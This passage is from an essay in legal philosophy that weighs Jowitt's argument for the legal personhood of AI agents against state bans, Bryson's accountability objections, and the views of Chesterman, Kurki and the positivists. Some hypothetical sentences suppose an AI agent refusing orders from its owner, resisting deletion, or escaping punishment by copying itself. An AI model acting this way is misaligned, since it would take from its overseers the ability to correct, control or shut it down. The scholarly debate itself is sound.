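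The paper's view of legal personality was also broader than the one in paragraph 59(f). Its list of what the status usually includes, reproduced in Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025), covers powers such as owning property and suing as well as obligations. The power to sue would make a considerable difference to the warehouse robot, because it could at least bring a claim against its owner.

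An AI agent would still need rights to claim. Companies have everything on that list, yet their shareholders can wind them up whenever they like. An AI with the same rights as a company could own a bank account but would have no legal defence against deletion. Gewirth's conception of well-being begins with life, so a legal status that satisfied Jowitt would have to protect an AI agent's continued existence in some way. The Commission's approach would allow this, because it lets different legal persons have different rights and obligations.

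Legal Futures also quotes the Commission's distinction between AI systems that have owners or controllers behind them and those that are entirely separate legal persons. An AI agent would presumably have to be the second kind. The Commission noted that such systems would need a means of identification, like people's names and national insurance numbers, and that the law would need a way to punish them for crimes. Issuing a number would not settle whether the legal person was the model or a single run of it.

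### Laws that rule AI out

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, and Utah followed with House Bill 249, which became law on 20 March 2024, as Jowitt and Sir Colin Birss note in *Can a Machine Be a Person?*, published in Middle Templar. They mention the Utah law because they thought a legislature might be better placed than a court to settle the matter, since people find it hard to see past the ordinary meaning of "person". Jowitt could hold that view and still disagree with Utah's decision.

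Utah's statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. It also covers animals, plants, land and bodies of water, so Utah could not make a river a legal person, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui. Jowitt's argument allows the exclusion of rivers, as long as they are not agents, but it may not allow the exclusion of all animals, because he thinks some of them may be agents.

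Suppose that in 2040 researchers establish that an AI in Salt Lake City has purposes of its own, and its owner plans to delete it. Their evidence would be irrelevant under Utah's law, which fails both parts of Jowitt's test because it excludes AI as such and makes no exception for an AI that changes. Paragraph 59(f) might at least have given the AI a legal status, although one without useful rights.

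Jowitt's theory implies that the ban is not valid law as applied to that AI. The ban could still be valid for a chatbot that wants nothing, so it may not wrong any AI at present. A judge in Utah would very probably apply it in both cases. Even if she set the ban aside, she would need another legal basis for recognising the AI.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is more ambitious. It would declare all AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and prevent them from marrying, owning property or managing companies. A legislature can decide what the law treats as sentient, but its decision isn't evidence of whether AI systems are sentient. Jowitt's test also depends on agency rather than sentience, so his argument would still apply to any AI in Ohio that was an agent, even if the bill passed.

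People can support such bans without being hostile to future minds. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) argues that legislators must first judge whether AI systems are more like tools or more like nonhuman animals, and that the first view is more defensible. If AI is a tool, ordinary product liability law applies, and the people who make and use it remain responsible. The paper accepts that other precedents may be relevant where a court or legislature treats AI as a more autonomous entity. Another argument for a ban is that a company could put a risky business in the name of an AI with no money, leaving anyone the business injured unable to collect compensation.

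That danger is a good reason to keep humans liable, but it does not require a ban on personhood. Employers are liable for many of their employees' mistakes, yet employees are still persons. A state could likewise make owners liable for whatever their AI systems do and leave the question of rights open. The tool argument is stronger, because Jowitt's theory does not require the law to grant tools anything. But the argument supports a ban only while AI systems really are tools, and Utah's statute would still apply if they became more than that.

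A later legislature could repeal the ban, but the AI would have no vote and no standing to ask for repeal, and its owner might have a financial interest in opposing it.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* accepts that AI personhood could do harm and that the bills respond to real public concerns. It still calls the bills premature, partly because the more recent ones confuse corporate personhood with human personhood. Someone who fears that AI will acquire human rights may not object to a limited status for settling commercial disputes, but a blanket ban would prevent both.

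*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a *California Law Review* article on AI and embryos, argues more generally that legislators should have consistent reasons for granting or refusing personhood. According to the article, no scholarly theory of personhood treats genetics as the only qualification. States that exclude AI because it is not human have to explain why companies remain legal persons. They can answer that companies are groups of human beings, which is at least consistent, but Jowitt would say that this answer still leaves out an agent that belongs to no such group.

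### Jowitt's submission on digital assets

Jowitt has also raised the issue directly with legislators. The House of Lords had called for evidence on the Property (Digital Assets etc) Bill, which was meant to confirm that digital assets are a distinct form of property. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things a person can physically possess and rights a person can enforce in court. Assets such as cryptocurrency tokens did not clearly fit either.

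In a January 2025 briefing, Jowitt reports telling the bill committee that the change might unintentionally affect whether an algorithm can conceive an invention under intellectual property law. According to the briefing, property cannot participate in a legal system, so if Parliament confirmed that algorithms were property, it would presumably be harder to argue that one could be an inventor.

The bill became law on 2 December 2025. Its central provision says that a thing can be the object of personal property rights even if it belongs to neither of the traditional categories. This removes an objection to treating something as property, but does not declare any particular thing to be property. A lawyer acting for an AI agent could accept the whole Act and still argue that her client was not a "thing". The Act therefore passes the lenient version of Jowitt's test, although a judge used to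 treating software as property might find her argument hard to accept.

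## The case against, and how the article has been received

Jowitt wrote partly in answer to a September 2017 article in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They concluded that making AI systems legal persons would be morally unnecessary and legally troublesome, but they accepted that a legislature could do it, because they regarded legal personality as a useful fiction that a legal system can apply to almost anything.

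Bryson and her co-authors base their argument on the purpose of a legal system. They say it should further the material interests of the persons it recognises and enforce sufficiently weighty moral rights. When equally weighty moral rights conflict, it should prefer those of human beings. They admit that this preference is speciesism, but consider it a mild kind.

They also concede that if robots had moral rights, or were on course to acquire them, giving robots some legal rights would serve the law's purposes. This brings them closer to Jowitt than their conclusion suggests. But they doubt that anyone will ever design such a robot, and point out that people can choose not to. A state could ban the attempt, as many ban human cloning, or limit it to small projects that never become commercial products.

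Nobody wrongs an AI by never building it, so this argument is a good reason for caution about what to build. It is not much help once somebody has built an agent, by accident or in breach of a ban. Bryson and her co-authors say lawmakers would then still have to check for conflicts with the rights of existing persons.

### A debtor with nobody behind it

Their main worry is accountability, and their best example is the International Tin Council. A group of states had created the Council as a separate legal person and used it to try to control the world tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords held in 1989 that the creditors' contracts were with the Council alone, so the states owed them nothing.

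A manufacturer could use an AI to avoid liability, as people sometimes use companies. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company and hold the people behind it liable, but they rarely do, and there may be nobody behind an AI that nobody directs. The law could require the AI's creator to put money in an account for victims, but that money could run out. When a human being cannot pay, a court can still order an apology or a prison sentence, but Bryson and her co-authors doubt that either would achieve much with a robot.

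Jowitt and Birss mention in Middle Templar that Air Canada, when sued in British Columbia over wrong advice from its chatbot, suggested that the chatbot had acted out of its own agency. The airline lost, but it might have had a better chance if the chatbot had been a legal person.

Bryson has since hardened her position. In a 2026 blog post, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, she writes that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, so making any artefact a legal person would damage justice and democracy. She adds that anything people can manufacture and copy quickly would become "just a vector of power for capital" if it were given responsibility.

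The point about copying is the stronger of the two. Suppose a company ran ten thousand copies of an AI agent. If each could vote, the company might control an election, and if each could sue, it would have ten thousand possible claimants on its side. This is a strong reason to withhold the vote from AI systems, but a weaker reason to let the company torment or delete any of them. However, a company might also make copies precisely because nobody would be allowed to switch them off.

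### Jowitt's reply

Jowitt answers that Bryson and her co-authors define legal personhood too narrowly. Drawing on the legal scholar S. M. Solaiman, they require a legal person to be able to know and exercise its rights, and to be subject to the sanctions that the law ordinarily applies to humans. An infant fails both conditions, and so does a river, yet Bryson and her co-authors mention the Whanganui River as a legal person.

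Jowitt cites this definition in his companion paper on novel beings. Soon afterwards, he cites New Zealand's Whanganui Act, an Indian ruling on rivers and the English statute that sets a minimum age of criminal responsibility, all of which suggest that legal personhood is wider than the definition allows.

Jowitt is right about the definition of legal personhood, but correcting it does not remove the worry about accountability. It may make the worry worse, since Bryson and her co-authors fear a legal person that is exempt from sanctions. A river's exemption from punishment raises little concern because a river does not run a business, as an AI system might.

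Jowitt could reply that owners should stay liable for what their AI systems do, which works while the owner is in control. But on Gewirth's argument an AI agent has a right to freedom, and if it used that right to stop taking orders, it would be hard to justify holding its former owner liable for what it did next.

The AI would then have to answer for itself, and on this point Jowitt's theory has an advantage over the 2017 proposal for electronic persons. An agent in Gewirth's sense has something to lose, because it values its purposes and needs freedom and well-being to pursue them. Chesterman observes that a fine would deter an AI only if it were programmed to seek economic gain without regard to the criminal law. An agent that cared about something else might be deterred by the threat of losing that. The accountability objection is therefore strongest against personhood for machines without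 purposes of their own, which Jowitt's argument does not require. Victims would still need compulsory insurance, and courts would need a way to stop an offender from escaping punishment by copying itself.

None of this settles whose rights should prevail when those of a human being and an AI agent conflict and are equally weighty. Bryson and her co-authors would favour the human being. Jowitt says the law must recognise agents regardless of their origins, which makes it hard to justify favouring the human on the basis of species.

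### Chesterman and Kurki

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, agrees with Bryson about policy. In 2020 he argued that the gaps in accountability are often overstated, and that giving AI legal personality would shift responsibility away from people who now bear it. He also saw little need for AI personality elsewhere in the law, because trading algorithms already make binding contracts for the firms that use them, and a regulator can recall a dangerous product without convicting the product of an offence.

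In the draft chapter *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and, for now, none should. He warns against what Neil Richards and William Smart call the "android fallacy", the temptation to see moral agency in any machine that behaves socially. But he now accepts that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every domain, might force lawyers to rethink what law is.

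Jowitt can accept that no legal system must recognise an AI as a legal person today, provided that no existing AI is an agent. But he would object to Chesterman's account of why personhood has expanded in the past. Chesterman calls the expansion a political achievement that reflects "evolving moral sentiment, not ontological discovery". Jowitt thinks a legislature that recognised an AI agent would be acknowledging a claim the AI already had.

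Visa Kurki's bundle theory challenges a different part of the argument. If legal personhood consists of many separable rights, duties and powers, "Is this AI a person?" is too blunt a question. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, show how much an AI's legal status could vary. An AI with a status like a child's would have protection against harm, but somebody else would have to make its contracts. An AI with a status like a company's could make contracts and bring lawsuits but would have few protections. A campaigner for AI welfare might want the first status and an investor the second, and both could say they supported AI personhood.

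Jowitt can accommodate most of this. He requires personhood only where legal rights depend on it, so he could tell a legislature that accepts Kurki's theory which parts of the bundle an agent needs. These would presumably include protection from destruction, freedom from being owned and access to the courts, but perhaps not the power to run a company. Bryson and her co-authors also treat personality as divisible and want lawmakers to specify each right and duty. They might all disagree less about particular rights than they do about the word "person".

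### Can legislators decide who is a person?

Positivists say that lawmakers can decide whether an AI is a legal person, subject to whatever limits their own legal system imposes. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held an austere version of this view. Rivers explains in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars* (2026) that Kelsen thought a legal person is simply a bundle of legal rights and obligations, and that legal norms derive only from other legal norms. On that view, an AI's agency has no legal effect until a legal norm gives it one.

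A positivist can resist Jowitt's argument about validity without going as far as Kelsen. Jowitt reasons that law exists to guide action, and that a rule requiring what Gewirth's principle forbids gives nobody a sound reason to act. But things often fail at their purpose without ceasing to be what they are. A map that misleads walkers is still a map. Utah's ban on AI personhood sets out what officials must do, and they will probably comply whether or not they have a sound reason to.

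Jowitt could respond that a judge who applies the ban to an AI agent contradicts herself, since she must accept that the AI has rights. The positivist can grant this. A lawyer in Salt Lake City need not endorse the ban to advise a client that no AI can be a legal person there, just as an atheist can explain what canon law requires. If the judge contradicts herself by enforcing the ban, that is a reason for her to refuse or resign, but it does not follow that she was mistaken about what the rule was.

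In the abstract of his 2026 article, Jowitt objects that existing approaches treat legal personality as a social fact separate from morality, and so assume positivism. That is a fair description of Bryson and her co-authors, who write that an entity's inherent characteristics do not determine whether it is a legal person. But this objection seems to be the weakest step in Jowitt's case, because identifying an assumption does not refute it.

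Court practice gives the positivist some support. Novelli and colleagues report an empirical study by Nadia Banteka of how US courts decide whether artificial entities are legal persons. The most common condition was a basis in statute (45%), followed by the ability to sue and be sued (15%). A natural lawyer can reply that these figures show what courts do, not what courts ought to count as law. The second condition is also circular, because the ability to sue normally results from being a legal person.

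Positivism is harder to defend when the statutes give no answer. Rivers cites John Finnis's complaint that approaches like Kelsen's give judges no guidance on identifying law and rights after a revolution, and Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should look for the moral principles behind legal rules. An AI's first claim to personhood might be such a hard case. But these objections support using morality to interpret unclear law, and Utah's statute is clear.

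Rivers accepts that legal personhood generally depends on moral personhood, but rejects the usual assumption that both must rest on an intrinsic property such as dignity or sentience, because companies are legal persons and have neither. Jowitt avoids this problem by treating agency as sufficient for legal personhood but not necessary.

To persuade a fair-minded positivist, Jowitt would need to explain why a rule that fails to give sound reasons is not law at all, rather than defective law. It would also help if he could show that judges have disregarded clear statutes on personhood and that other lawyers agreed these judges were applying the law, not changing it. If positivists could describe every such case equally well as judges making new law, a fair reader would have little reason to give up positivism.

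### Would an agent without feelings have rights?

Jowitt's threshold requires choice and desire but does not mention pleasure or pain. Many people who take AI rights seriously look for the capacity to feel instead. Chesterman says that comparing AI with oppressed humans overlooks the difference between sentience and simulation. A sceptic may doubt that anything without feelings matters for its own sake.

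Bryson and her co-authors are wary of making consciousness the test. They complain that scholars use the word for several different things, and sometimes define it so that moral obligations follow automatically. These problems make it harder to show either that an AI has what matters or that it lacks it.

If having a desire requires feeling something, every agent has feelings and the two thresholds are nearly the same. But if desires are only states that steer behaviour, an AI could have them without any inner life, and it is less clear that frustrating them would wrong it.

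A woman whose illness has left her unable to enjoy anything or feel distress might still want to finish the history of her village that she began years ago, and work on it every morning. Burning the manuscript would surely wrong her, even if she felt nothing when she found out. This suggests that purposes matter apart from pleasure and pain. But she is still conscious, so the example does not show that purposes would matter in a being that experienced nothing. A convincing example of purposes mattering in such a being would help Jowitt a great deal, but it is hard to think of one. Experiments could show whether an AI has states that work like desires, but not whether such states are enough to give it rights.

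Rivers's thesis shows that the law could also give rights to unfeeling machines for people's sake. Rivers presumes that humanoid sex robots are not sentient, but defends a legal right for them to be secure from sexual violence because permitting it would damage the terms on which citizens live together as equals. A legislature could accept this reasoning without believing that anyone can wrong a robot, so a law based on it would not be evidence for Jowitt's view.

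### Could an artefact be an agent at all?

If no artefact could be an agent, Jowitt's argument would never apply to a machine, even if it were sound. Bryson's claim that no artefact can be a human being's peer is slightly different, because an agent does not have to be anybody's peer. Young children and perhaps some animals act for their own purposes without being adult humans' political or legal equals.

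The claim that no manufactured thing can be an agent is hard to defend. If scientists could assemble a human body cell by cell, and it acted and spoke like any other person, few people would deny that it was an agent just because it had been manufactured. That example does not show that software could be an agent. Someone might think that agency depends on having a living body that can be hungry or die, which would exclude today's AI systems but not the assembled human.

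Novelli and colleagues also attribute the disagreement to different definitions of rationality. Some AI systems are already rational if the word means only elementary planning or pattern recognition, but they may not be on a more demanding definition. Jowitt's definition seems undemanding because it requires so few abilities, but "choose" and "desire" can each have a weak or a strong sense. A chess program chooses a move in the weak sense. Gewirth's argument requires the strong sense because the agent must value its purposes.

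A fair reader should become more open to AI agency if a system showed the signs missing from the billing job, such as purposes nobody had assigned it. The sceptical view would be stronger if such apparent purposes regularly disappeared when somebody reworded the instructions. In *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects*, Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo found no reason in the nature of robots and AI to treat them as legal subjects, but they limited that conclusion to the technology as it stood in 2022. This makes it easier to defend than Bryson's claim about all artefacts.

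### Who has responded to the article

Jowitt's article seems to have attracted little sustained discussion. Novelli and colleagues cite it as one of five works that represent "moderate, possibilist perspectives". They say that scholars with such perspectives often want AI's legal personhood to depend on broad social and political considerations rather than strictly legal criteria. This description fits Jowitt poorly, because he thinks agency alone can settle the matter, whatever society prefers. They do not discuss his use of Gewirth or his claim about validity.

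Bertolini and Episcopo list the article in their references, but cite Finnis when they describe natural law theory. Rivers's thesis has several pages on whether legal personhood depends on morality, but does not list Jowitt in its bibliography.

In November 2025, the PhilPapers entry for Jowitt's article showed 40 downloads and no citing works. These figures are a poor measure of readership, because the article is free to read elsewhere and the index had evidently missed some citations. One likely reason for the lack of discussion is that most lawyers writing about AI personhood want to know who should pay for accidents, which Jowitt's argument does not cover.

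His 2023 book, *Agency, Morality and Law*, has had a warmer reception, but as general legal theory rather than as a case for AI. Newcastle University's profile of Jowitt quotes a review in the *American Journal of Jurisprudence* that calls it "methodologically rich" and one in *Jurisprudence* that finds it "well argued, compelling", though a university profile can be expected to quote favourable passages. The Society of Legal Scholars shortlisted the book for its 2023 Peter Birks Prize, and the Edinburgh Legal Theory Festival held a symposium on it in 2024. Since the article depends on the same theory of law, this attention gives some reason to take its foundations seriously, but it does not show that the reviewers accept what Jowitt says about machines.
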